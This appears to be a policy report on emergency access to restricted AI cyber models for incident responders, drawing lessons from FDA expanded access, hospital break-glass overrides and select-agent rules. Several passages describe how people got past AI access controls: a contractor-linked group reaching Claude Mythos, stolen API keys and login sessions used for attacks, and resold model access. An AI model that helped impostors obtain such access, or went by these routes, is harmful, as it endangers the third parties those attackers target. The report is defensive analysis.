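In an ordinary request, a judge provides a second check that does not depend on the police email system. The emergency procedure removed that check without adding an equally independent one. Under Apple's guidelines, the requesting officer's supervisor "may be contacted", but this step was optional. Employees who think a stranger could die while they make a phone call have a strong reason to skip it. If they wrongly refuse a request, they may share the blame for a death, whereas a customer harmed by a wrong disclosure may never find out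 about it.

The forgeries began in January 2021 or earlier, about 14 months before the first press reports, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Some companies may have noticed before the press reports and kept quiet. Researchers suspected that some of the senders were minors in Britain and the United States, so the method does not seem to have required the resources of a state.

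The practice continued after it was publicized. In November 2024, more than three years after the campaign began, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were still using hacked government email addresses to send fraudulent requests. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the FBI had seen more posts on criminal forums about how emergency requests work and more stolen police and government logins offered for sale. A criminal who bought a police login could pose as an officer without having to hack a police department.

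Nobody has published the share of emergency requests that were false. NewsNation's *Apple, Meta turned over user data to hackers* reports that Apple received 1,162 emergency requests from 29 countries, but this figure includes any forgeries that Apple failed to recognise.

An AI developer that offered emergency access could be deceived in the same way, since an intruder may control the victim's email. Apple could not take back a customer's address once it had sent it, but a developer that discovers an impostor after an hour can still cut off the rest of the session. The developer could not, however, recall a working exploit that the model had already written.

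### Exceptions that became routine

Stanislaw Burzynski, a Houston doctor, spent decades treating cancer patients with antineoplastons, substances he first extracted from human urine. According to RAPS (2016), a professional body for people who work on medical regulation, the US National Cancer Institute says there is no evidence that he has cured any patient or extended anyone's life.

In February 1996, a federal judge in a criminal case against Burzynski ruled that he could give the drug only through FDA-approved trials. Patients who wanted to continue the treatment were appearing at congressional hearings and protesting against the FDA. Prosecutors warned the agency that a deal would ruin their case, but it let Burzynski set up nearly identical small trials for every disease his clinic treated, and eventually 71 were running at once. Patients could also receive the drug through "special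 exceptions", a form of single-patient expanded access.

The exceptions soon became a large part of the clinic's work. *The Antineoplaston Anomaly*, an investigation by the cancer research and policy newsletter The Cancer Letter, reports that in 1997 Burzynski treated 538 patients in trials and 425 under special exceptions. The exceptions covered 44% of these patients and averaged more than one a day.

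FDA doctors reviewed these requests and allowed an exception only if standard treatment was unlikely to cure the patient. Many may have looked reasonable on their own, because the patients were seriously ill and wanted the drug. But a test applied to one patient at a time does not account for how many exceptions the same clinic already has, or whether the earlier ones helped.

The other checks in expanded access were also weak here. Burzynski was the treating doctor, the drug's inventor and its manufacturer, and the ethics board belonged to the Burzynski Research Institute. The FDA was the only real outsider, and almost nobody filtered the requests before they reached it.

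The ethics board's own record was poor. According to FDAnews' *IRB's Approval of Studies Comes Under FDA Fire*, the board did not report that 15 people in a study had started receiving a drug without approval, though minutes from a 2008 meeting show it knew. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of a February 2013 inspection, the board put special exceptions for adults and children through a shortened review, and the full board approved them only months later.

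After that inspection, the board proposed to write the shortened review into its procedures. The FDA called this unacceptable and said the board had apparently confused the shortened review with the separate exemption for emergencies, though these cases were not emergencies. The FDA now accepts approval by a single board member in such cases, so the shortcut would matter less today, but a board that belongs to the organisation selling the treatment would still be a problem. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of alternative medicine, reports that the FDA also found a more basic failure, which was that the board had not made sure the FDA had agreed to a special exception before treatment began.

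The drug put patients at risk because it contained so much sodium that a high dose gave them 2.6 times the body's normal total every day. The FDA calculated from Burzynski's data that 4% of patients in the trials had died while taking part, and that high sodium levels may have contributed to the deaths of 1.7% of those enrolled in 1997. These patients were seriously ill, and the figures do not cover the special exceptions. Burzynski told The Cancer Letter that the clinic had brought sodium levels back to normal in all but two cases. The clinic's marketing nevertheless described the drug as non-toxic.

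Doctors also learned very little from the exceptions. The FDA said Burzynski had treated several thousand patients over two decades, mostly without collecting enough information to show whether the drug was safe or effective. David Parkinson, a cancer researcher at the drug company Novartis, thought the trials and exceptions served to deliver the treatment, not to answer any scientific question.

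The FDA could detect the problem from the figures in the clinic's annual reports, but it had trouble acting on them. It did stop granting exceptions for breast cancer and the most common type of lung cancer after the trial data showed no benefit. It later put all of Burzynski's trials on hold, inspected the clinic and lifted the hold in 2014, a decision that Science-Based Medicine considered puzzling given the inspectors' findings. In April 2016 the agency again barred the institute from enrolling new patients or resuming treatment, according to RAPS. According to one newspaper, the FDA had been trying to stop Burzynski since 1978.

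Prosecutors had also failed to stop Burzynski, whose two criminal trials in 1997 ended in a hung jury and an acquittal. Patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive were sympathetic witnesses, and each new exception added more people who would suffer, or believed they would, if the agency stopped granting exceptions. An exception is probably easiest to end before many people depend on it.

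Hospitals have had a less dramatic version of the same problem with patient records. Staff can normally open only the records of patients they are treating, but an emergency doctor may need an unconscious stranger's history immediately. Many hospitals therefore provide break-glass access, which lets staff override these limits in an emergency and logs each use for later review.

In 2006 the Norwegian researchers Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg published a study of access logs from a hospital system with an emergency override. Staff used it so often, and for so many patients, that Røstad and Edsberg did not think it could count as an exception. Users had to give a reason, but many picked a standard one from a list or wrote something uninformative. The logs also had far too many entries for anyone to check for misuse.

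Most of this use was probably honest. Patients move between wards and specialists advise on each other's cases, and if the normal permissions don't allow for this, staff will use the override to do their jobs. The review afterwards failed because of the volume of overrides. A nosy employee reading a neighbour's file would have looked much like hundreds of colleagues doing ordinary work. The study doesn't show whether, or how quickly, the hospital detected such people. It covers one system and is 20 years old, so newer systems may well do better.

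The same thing could happen with AI models. If ordinary safety classifiers keep blocking harmless log analysis, as they did at Hugging Face, responders will request emergency access for routine work. The developer's reviewers would then have to find the occasional impostor among many honest users who should never have needed an exception. Making the ordinary classifiers more accurate would therefore also make emergency access safer.

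### Exceptions as publicity

A company can also follow the rules for an exception and then mislead people about what it means. CytoDyn, a US biotechnology company, was developing the antibody drug leronlimab, mainly against HIV. In the spring of 2020, doctors gave it to some severely ill Covid-19 patients through emergency requests to the FDA, and CytoDyn publicised encouraging reports about them. Some of the patients improved, but there was no comparison group.

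CytoDyn also ran two placebo-controlled trials, which could show whether its drug worked against Covid-19. In May 2021, the FDA made an unusual public statement about the unapproved drug, saying that the data from the two trials did not support a benefit. The company had been drawing attention to better results in one subgroup of the larger trial, but among enough small groups of patients, one will often do well by chance.

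In December 2024, a federal jury in Maryland convicted Nader Pourhassan, CytoDyn's former chief executive, of securities fraud, wire fraud and insider trading. The case concerned what he had told investors about the drug leronlimab, including the status of CytoDyn's FDA applications, and the sale of shares while investors were misinformed. CytoDyn could publicise emergency treatments with the drug, but the jury did not find that doctors had misused expanded access or that their patients should not have received it.

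When the FDA reviews an emergency request, it checks the patient's need and the drug's risks, but not what the manufacturer later tells shareholders. Although FDA rules forbid companies to promote an investigational drug as safe or effective, the agency does not approve press releases in advance, so it can generally correct a false impression only after people have formed it. In this case the correction came about a year after the first publicity, and the verdict came more than three years after that.

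Using emergency access to AI for promotion is probably a smaller danger, because it would not help anyone break into a network. A security company might advertise that a developer had trusted it with a restricted model, and clients might mistake this for a general endorsement.

### Access that reached the wrong people

Diversion means using legitimately granted access for another purpose or passing it to another person. It can happen even if the developer vetted the original user perfectly, and stealing access has much the same result.

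A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where the model was. Its members reportedly used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

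Anthropic confirmed part of this account, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The claims about the group's methods and intentions come from Bloomberg's reporting.

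If that reporting is right, Anthropic had vetted its partners, but the vendor's systems did not reliably check whether each Mythos user was on the approved list. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, up to three weeks after getting in. Either Anthropic hadn't noticed by then or it hadn't managed to shut the group out. Either failure would be worrying in an emergency scheme, where the developer would know much less about the users than Anthropic knew about its own contractors.

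David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, which Lindner estimated meant thousands of people. More users do make a leak more likely, since each one might share or lose a login, but Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have obtained the model is speculation.

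Anthropic's later and broader report on criminal misuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in those cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is fairly good evidence that criminals were not using the restricted models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that no careful spy was using a single stolen account, because Anthropic might not have detected one.

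Many of these attackers did not have to deceive Anthropic, because they could steal API keys from its customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one such key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and attacked other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys.

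A key works for anyone who has it. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity appear to come from the owner. Impersonating the owner would be especially useful with gated access, because developers expect approved security firms to ask for malware analysis or exploit testing, which would be suspicious from an unknown user. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys every week, which would have shortened the three-week case unless the thieves could steal the new key too.

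Thieves can also steal a login session, the record that keeps a user signed in, which lets them skip the password and second proof of identity. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic began locking some users out of Claude in August 2026 because malware had stolen their sessions. Locking an account stops the thief but also shuts out the owner, which could be as damaging as a refusal for a responder in the middle of an attack.

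An identity check may correctly identify a customer without establishing who uses the account afterwards. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services, then took over the newly verified sessions.

The same group deliberately targeted AI companies, attacking about 30 of them in roughly four days. It also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. Anthropic says that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. An emergency route would give these groups another target, probably an attractive one if it offered the same capability with less vetting.

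Stolen access is also resold. Fortune (2026) described services that resell access to leading Western models, including one network that, according to Anthropic, ran tens of thousands of accounts at once. One group of sellers offered cheap access to Claude but secretly connected buyers to a different model, while its software stole the buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

In November 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked this trade to attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers have repurposed this software, which developers originally wrote for authorised security testing.

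The NCSC's finding concerns resold access in general, and ordinary accounts and stolen keys are enough to supply that market. The agency did not say that anyone had resold access from a vetted programme such as Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability from these tools. Vetted access would presumably sell for more than an ordinary account because the model would refuse fewer requests, but there seems to be no public case of such a sale.

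## Where does the comparison with drugs hold, and where does it fail?

Emergency access to experimental drugs has a good deal in common with emergency access to restricted AI models, but the two differ in several ways that affect how an emergency exception should work. In particular, drug law was not designed to deal with impostors. Few criminals pose as dying patients to get experimental cancer drugs, but many pose as legitimate users to get AI models.

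### What carries over

| Feature | In drug law | With restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | A patient may die before the FDA approves the drug | An intruder may spread before the developer approves the responder |
| Uncertain benefit | Most drugs that enter trials never win approval | Most evidence on AI in incident response comes from pilots and controlled tests |
| Slow gatekeeper | Up to 30 days for an ordinary request | Two days or more |
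| Size of the exception | One patient, or everyone who needs the product | One victim, or every firm facing the same flaw |
| Review afterwards | A written application within 15 working days | The developer's own record of each request |

Expanded access requires that the patient have no satisfactory alternative, and this condition carries over only partly to incident response. It makes more sense for exploits and work on live systems than for log analysis, which an open-weight model can often handle. A developer that applied it to every request would refuse the safest help and grant mainly the most dangerous, because that is where its models are furthest ahead of open ones.

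Expanded access must also not draw patients away from trials, and emergency AI access should likewise not draw companies away from ordinary vetting. If an emergency grant offered as much as standing approval with fewer checks, companies would have little reason to apply in advance, so the grant should offer less and expire soon.

The benefit is easier to check in cybersecurity than in medicine. A doctor treating one patient often cannot tell whether the drug helped, but a responder can usually test a model's explanation or patch soon after receiving it. A developer could therefore extend a responder's access based on results from the first few hours.

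Review after the event works only if people send in the information, and drug companies have not always done so. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of the commitments. An AI developer is better placed because it already has a record of every request. But that record doesn't show what happened on the victim's network, so the developer could require a short report before it extends or renews access.

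### Strangers bear the risk

A patient who takes an experimental drug bears most of the risk and can usually decide whether to accept it. The FDA can also accept more risk when the disease is worse.

Neither argument works for an exploit, because the people an impostor would attack have not consented, and the requester's desperate situation does not make the exploit less dangerous to them. An emergency can justify a faster decision, but the capability a developer grants should depend on how much harm an impostor could do with it.

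Medical products can also affect people who don't use them. A false antibody test result could lead someone to infect a neighbour, and some biologics carry risks that can spread from person to person. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that infectious disease specialists often know many of the warning signs, whereas the risks of advanced AI may spread in ways nobody knows how to measure.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, finds that the agency concentrates on risks to life from using a product, including accidental misuse. Those risks are a different problem from deliberate attacks on strangers.

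### No doctor to confirm the attack

A doctor who requests an unapproved drug has normally examined the patient and could lose their licence for lying. Nobody needs a licence to report a cyberattack, and an outsider cannot easily examine the affected network. The developer must therefore rely largely on evidence of identity where medicine would rely on a diagnosis. It has to confirm, through a channel the intruder does not control, that the requester acts for the owner of the affected systems.

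In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies the power of technology companies, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug even after the FDA has approved it. The institute finds no similar professional obligations in AI. Without a licensed profession, a developer needs other people to vouch for requesters, and those people must stand to lose something valuable, such as their own access, if they vouch for an impostor.

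Licensing has limits as a safeguard, since Burzynski had a licence and still turned exceptions into a large part of the clinic's business. A person who vouches for a victim should therefore not profit from the access, or at least should not be the only one who checks.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An attacker can copy an exploit and use it against thousands of systems, whereas a patient uses up a dose of a drug. Tutt (2017), who proposed an FDA-style federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*, saw a similar problem in that other people can copy, modify and use an algorithm in ways its author never imagined.

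The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that an approval gate works best after a risk can be identified but before it can spread out of control. When a developer grants emergency access, an exploit can spread once it leaves the developer's servers, so the developer should check exploits before releasing them. Where possible, it could run the exploit on its own servers against a copy of the victim's system and return only the result.

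The developer can end access in seconds, which is a great advantage over a drug regulator. A doctor cannot take back a dose, and the AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power over a product drops sharply once it is on the market. The developer can also watch requests as they arrive. These abilities let it grant access on weaker evidence than the FDA would need and keep checking the requester's identity during the work, as long as its early answers would do little harm if the requester were an impostor.

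### The developer decides alone

Under expanded access, the manufacturer and the FDA decide separately, whereas an AI developer both supplies the model and decides who may use it. It may refuse too often if it fears publicity about a misused model, or approve too easily if the requester is an important customer. It also sees only the requests it receives, so an impostor whom Anthropic has refused can try OpenAI an hour later. Someone outside the company should at least be able to review its decisions afterwards, and developers need a way to warn each other about false requests.

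The US government does not currently approve AI models as it approves drugs. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review in which security agencies can see the most cyber-capable models early. It gave the government no authority to approve or block their release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A month later the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports.

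The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The FDA, by contrast, published its standard for Covid-19 vaccines in advance. The June export controls showed that the government can still act forcefully, but stopping a model's distribution is very different from deciding within hours whether one responder may use it.

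### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Proposals for an FDA for AI are mainly about whether a company may release a model, but some of their ideas apply to emergency exceptions. The agency Tutt proposes could approve an algorithm for only one purpose, such as cruise control on highways, and the law could punish anyone who used it for another. A developer could similarly restrict an emergency grant to named systems and a stated task. Penalties would discourage real security firms from exceeding those limits, but probably not a criminal who had applied under a false name.

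The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to prove that their most capable models are safe before release. In an emergency, the requester has to supply part of the proof, because only the requester can show that the attack is real. According to the institute, the FDA lets medical software onto the market with more uncertainty about its risks than it accepts for drugs, but then monitors it continuously. That approach seems to suit emergency access better than drug approval does, since a developer can monitor a session much more closely than a doctor can monitor a patient at home.

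The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks FDA methods fit a specific application better than a general model, because nobody can list everything a general model might do. By that reasoning, a request for help with one incident should be easier to review than the whole model.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for full approval regulation exist yet. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later and detailed proposal, still urges governments to consider such regulation seriously. A regulator needs to identify the product, measure its risks and detect companies that evade the rules. All three are hard with AI, partly because other people can modify a model after its release. These objections apply less to an exception on a hosted model, because the developer knows exactly which model is running and can see what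 the user asks it to do.

In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson object to licensing itself, warning that it would lead to technological stagnation. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted access without a government licensing requirement. An emergency exception would loosen those restrictions, so people who dislike licensing have some reason to support it.

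### Controlled substances and select agents

US rules on addictive medicines and dangerous pathogens deal more directly with harm to other people than expanded access does. Schedule II of the Controlled Substances Act covers medicines with a high risk of abuse, such as oxycodone. Pharmacists normally need a written or electronic prescription to dispense them, but in an emergency they can accept one by telephone. The federal regulation *Definition of emergency situation* (eCFR) allows this only when the patient needs the drug immediately, no suitable alternative exists, and the doctor cannot reasonably provide a written prescription first.

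Under the procedure in the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Emergency Dispensing of Schedule II Medications* (2017), the pharmacist writes down the order at once and supplies only enough for the emergency. The doctor must send a signed prescription within seven days. If it does not arrive, the pharmacist must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to Elite Learning's *Tennessee Physician Ebook Continuing Education*.

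A pharmacist who does not know the doctor must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the caller is a registered prescriber. The regulation, as reproduced by LegalFix, suggests calling back on the number in the telephone directory, since an accomplice could answer a number supplied by the caller. Calling an independently obtained number might also have exposed the forged police requests that fooled Apple and Meta. AI developers could adopt this check almost unchanged. The limit on drug quantity is harder to copy, because a single working exploit may be enough for many attacks.

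The rules on select agents address harm to strangers more directly than drug rules do. Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, that could pose a severe threat to public health, according to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). A pathogen can multiply and spread, so it resembles an exploit more than a pill does. Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, nobody may work with a listed agent until the government has approved them following a security assessment by the Attorney General, so a supplier cannot rely on its own judgement alone.

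For small amounts of some toxins, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin under one researcher's control, the eCFR rules instead require the supplier to record who the recipient is and why they need the toxin, and to report suspicious activity. This suggests a similar division for AI, in which the developer checks requests for low-risk help itself and an outside body helps vet users of the most dangerous capabilities.

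Select-agent law also has a useful exception, reproduced by FindLaw, for laboratories that find a listed agent in a specimen sent for diagnosis. An unregistered laboratory may hold the agent temporarily if it secures and reports it, but must usually destroy it or transfer it to an authorised recipient within seven days. A responder who finds malware on a client's server is in a similar position, since the dangerous material arrived before anyone could apply for permission to study it. This supports letting responders analyse attack artefacts at Level 1 with fewer checks than they would need to create an exploit at Level 2.

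In a public health emergency, the health secretary can exempt a person or organisation from the select-agent rules for up to 30 days and can extend the exemption once for another 30. Emergency use authorizations have no such fixed limit. An AI developer could set a fixed limit too, though access for responding to one cyberattack should probably last days or even hours.

There is also a precedent for granting access before vetting is complete. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) describes provisional access for people whose security assessments were still under way. According to an accompanying Federal Register notice, the government introduced it in November 2003 because the Attorney General needed more time. Only applicants who had supplied all the required information by November 12 were eligible. The policy responded to slow vetting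 rather than an outbreak, but requiring a complete application would suit AI too, because a responder whose complete application is pending presents less risk than a stranger who applies during the attack.

The select-agent rules address third-party harm better than either expanded access or the controlled-substance rules, while the pharmacist's callback is a better guide to dealing with an impostor on the telephone. But select-agent controls apply to laboratories across the country, whereas an attacker can avoid a developer's vetting by downloading an open-weight model. The White House's August plan would not have closed that gap, because it exempted lower-cost open models from review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A developer deciding on an emergency request should therefore consider how much its model would add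 to what an impostor could already download.

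## Who could be approved before an attack begins?

A developer can do most of its vetting before an attack begins. Granting standing approval in advance would spare responders a wait of two days or more. If most victims had this approval, or could call a firm that did, developers would need emergency grants only for the few remaining victims.

### The case for early approval

Vetting before an attack is likely to be more reliable than vetting during one. The developer can contact several people at a company and wait for answers, and an intruder is less likely to be reading the company's email. When an attack comes, the developer only has to confirm that the caller belongs to an organisation it has already vetted. The FDA similarly saves time by reviewing a product's data before an emergency.

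Early approval also makes the remaining emergency requests easier to check. The Norwegian hospital had too many emergency overrides to review properly. A developer that receives five emergency requests a week can have a person examine each one, but at 500 a week it would probably have to automate the decision or approve most on trust.

WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from a technology company that sells security services, argues that every company that defends software should have a vetted account before its next incident, and adds that some applicants report getting approval within a business day. That is good advice for a company with a security team, but most companies will probably not follow it. An organisation that has never had a serious attack has little reason to buy security keys and fill in forms. According to OpenAI, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces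 had approval for Daybreak by September 2026. That is a tiny share of those that could be attacked, so standing approval can cover most emergencies only if approved organisations can help others.

### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, has a name for favouring defenders in this way. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* defines differential access as shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches:

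| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk | Everyone, with active encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk | Users the developer selects, with some defenders first |
| Deny by default | Highest-risk, comparable to a state's | A few chosen defenders |

The approaches form a continuum, and even the strictest, "deny by default", gives some defenders access. IAPS uses them to classify capabilities, but they also fit responders' requests. Explaining attack artefacts (Level 1) fits "promote", writing a proof of concept for a known flaw (Level 2) fits "manage", and using an agent that can attack live systems (Level 3) fits "deny by default".

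IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out a five-step process in which developers assess the model, set goals, assess and select defenders, choose one of three approaches to access, and put it into practice. In the third step, developers judge defenders by how securely they can use the capability and how much society depends on them. These criteria can conflict, which makes selection difficult. For example, a small water utility may supply a whole town but have only one IT employee, which makes it important to protect but poorly equipped to use the capability securely.

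In *Beyond Glasswing*, IAPS researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) also criticise the current access programmes for providing only access. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time but doesn't cure anyone. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to install them. A hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool without disrupting the hospital's work, and it can't get them quickly.

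Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also object that the programmes concentrate on finding flaws, even though hospitals and utilities often can't stop their systems to install a patch.

This criticism is strongest for Level 3, where an agent has to work safely inside an unfamiliar network. It is weaker for Level 1, because an analyst who already reads logs can paste in a script and ask what it does. Even then, someone must be skilled enough to notice a wrong answer.

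### Pools of vetted responders

Governments already vet private response firms in advance. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which had 47 private providers in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*). The reserve was created under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, which sets the rules for choosing providers and asking for their help (EUR-Lex).

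Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, instead approves firms that victims hire directly. Its scheme has a Standard Level for the attacks most organisations are likely to face and an Enhanced Level for sophisticated ones. The NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme Enhanced Level Scheme Standard* (2024) contains the requirements for the Enhanced Level.

| | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | UK Enhanced Level |
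|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Staff integrity and skill, secure systems, relevant experience, a check on who controls the firm | Standard Level membership, a chartered head consultant, a security certificate |
| Who can ask for help | National cyber authorities and the EU institutions' own response team | Any organisation that hires the firm |
| Time limit | A decision within 48 hours | A response within one hour, day or night, and staff travelling within one working day |
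| Supervision | A report from the user within two months of the end of support | A yearly report from the firm to the NCSC |

The EU's 48-hour maximum covers only the decision to help, and it is no faster than Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier. Britain's one-hour limit is much more useful to a victim, though it is still about twice the average breakout time CrowdStrike measured.

The Reserve became fully operational only at the beginning of 2026, so there is little record to judge it by. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists four incidents in which the agency provided response support in 2025, three of them under an earlier programme. An ordinary company can't apply to the Reserve. A national authority has to make the request, and the incident must be significant and affect a critical sector, so low use doesn't show that few victims needed help.

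Even this pool needed an emergency exception. In 2025 Moldova and Ukraine urgently needed support, and Moldova had elections that September. ENISA concluded that it could not help in time if it kept to the normal procurement deadlines and also checked who controlled the firms, so it used an exceptional negotiated procedure. Advance vetting works for the users and firms that a scheme has planned for, but the plan will usually leave some out.

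The number of British firms is less clear. NCC Group was one of the first six firms at what is now the Standard Level (NCC Group, 2023), and the total has probably grown since. At that level, the NCSC leaves much of the supervision to partners such as CREST, an industry body. IBTimes UK reported when the scheme began that these partners assess, admit, monitor and remove firms.

An AI developer could use some of this vetting. An Enhanced Level firm must be able to take malware apart, handle samples without infecting anything, and analyse at least 100 gigabytes of logs. Membership is therefore good evidence that a firm can do Level 1 work. It is weaker evidence for Level 2, because the standard doesn't test whether a firm can write exploits or keep them secure.

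Two other networks could help a developer identify responders, though neither is a pool of firms for hire. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is a worldwide association whose existing members sponsor new teams. If an unfamiliar team in another country requested access, the developer could ask the team's sponsors about it. FIRST doesn't send anyone to an incident, so it has no activation time.

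The US Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. It shares warnings about threats and supports members during incidents. Its membership records could help a developer confirm that a requester is a county water authority, but they would be poor evidence that the authority could keep a restricted model secure.

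### One firm, many victims

A developer can extend standing approval fastest through firms that many victims already use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with security providers and cloud companies because of their large customer bases. The developer vets the firm once, and the firm then checks each victim. The firm can do this better than the developer because it can visit the building and examine the affected machines to see whether there really is an attack. The firm risks losing its own access if it vouches for an impostor, but it also profits from each client, so the developer should audit some cases afterwards.

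For this to work well, developers would have to change their rules on client work. Anthropic could review a firm and its service together instead of one after the other, and accept membership of a national scheme as part of the evidence. A common European credential may become available. MLex's *Consultation open on EU cybersecurity certification scheme for managed services* (2026) reports that ENISA consulted on one between July and September. OpenAI, which handles client work through a separate partner programme, could publish its criteria and a target time for accepting new partners.

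Anthropic could also narrow its ban on showing clients raw output so that it covers only exploits. At Level 1, the client's engineers could then watch the explanations appear, which would help because they often know which server a command refers to. At Level 2, the firm could keep the exploit and tell the client whether the patch had stopped it.

In return, the firm could register each victim with the developer when work begins, listing the affected systems and an expected end date. It would not have to wait for a reply. If its staff then used the model against an unlisted system, the developer would have a clear reason to intervene.

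Contracts can also cause delay. The Cyber Solidarity Act requires the provider and the user to have an agreement covering liability, and the affected organisation can also be a party. ENISA prepares templates for these agreements in advance. A developer could do the same, with standard terms on how long it keeps a victim's logs and who pays if a firm leaks an exploit. The Act does not fully settle liability for damage to third parties, who are the people most at risk from a leak. It frees the Commission, ENISA and the authorities that request help from contractual liability for such damage.

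A firm can also run out of staff. If several authorities ask for the Reserve's help at the same time, ENISA ranks their requests by the severity of the incident, the importance of the victim and the risk of spread to other countries. A private firm is more likely to put its regular clients first. Britain's one-hour limit also applies to new customers, but it guarantees only a reply, so a firm dealing with 20 other victims may still have nobody to send.

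### Defenders who are left out

According to CREST's *NCSC CIR Standard Level*, the NCSC recommends that every British organisation, including small local companies and charities, use an assured firm when it is attacked. The victim still has to pay. The EU pays for the Reserve, and the cost need not be enormous. In one tender, ENISA sought three providers for nine member states, with a maximum budget of €18 million over four years, or about €500,000 per country per year. But the Reserve covers only critical sectors. In the United States, CSIS wants Congress to fund defence work by small businesses and local utilities.

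OpenAI has made the largest offer to such organisations. On September 3, 2026, it launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI aims to have defenders use this commitment within six months. The programme gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software.

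Much of what OpenAI could report at the launch came from earlier work. After attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. According to OpenAI, teams used this support to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, without interrupting water service. The company had also held two meetings for utilities, the second with participants from 40 states. A pilot with MS-ISAC was to give an initial group of public bodies and water systems access, training and direct help.

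OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion defenders have used since then, or how many small utilities have joined. The sum is also hard to interpret because much of it is a discount on OpenAI's own products. The water case is still encouraging because a developer offered access to victims who urgently needed it. The pilot may matter more than the money if MS-ISAC can supply the skilled people its members lack.

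Hospitals need something similar. Ee and Kraprayoon point to UPGRADE, a US government programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals, so that a mistake during testing can't harm a patient. These tools should prevent some attacks, but a hospital already under attack will usually need an outside firm.

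Responders outside the United States also risk being excluded or losing access later. Ee and Kraprayoon note that large American firms dominated Project Glasswing's first group of partners. OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend its frontline programme to partner countries within weeks. The EU checks who controls its Reserve firms to protect its security interests, but the strongest models those firms could use are American and could again become subject to US export controls. Even a European firm with standing approval would therefore be wise to keep an open-weight model ready.

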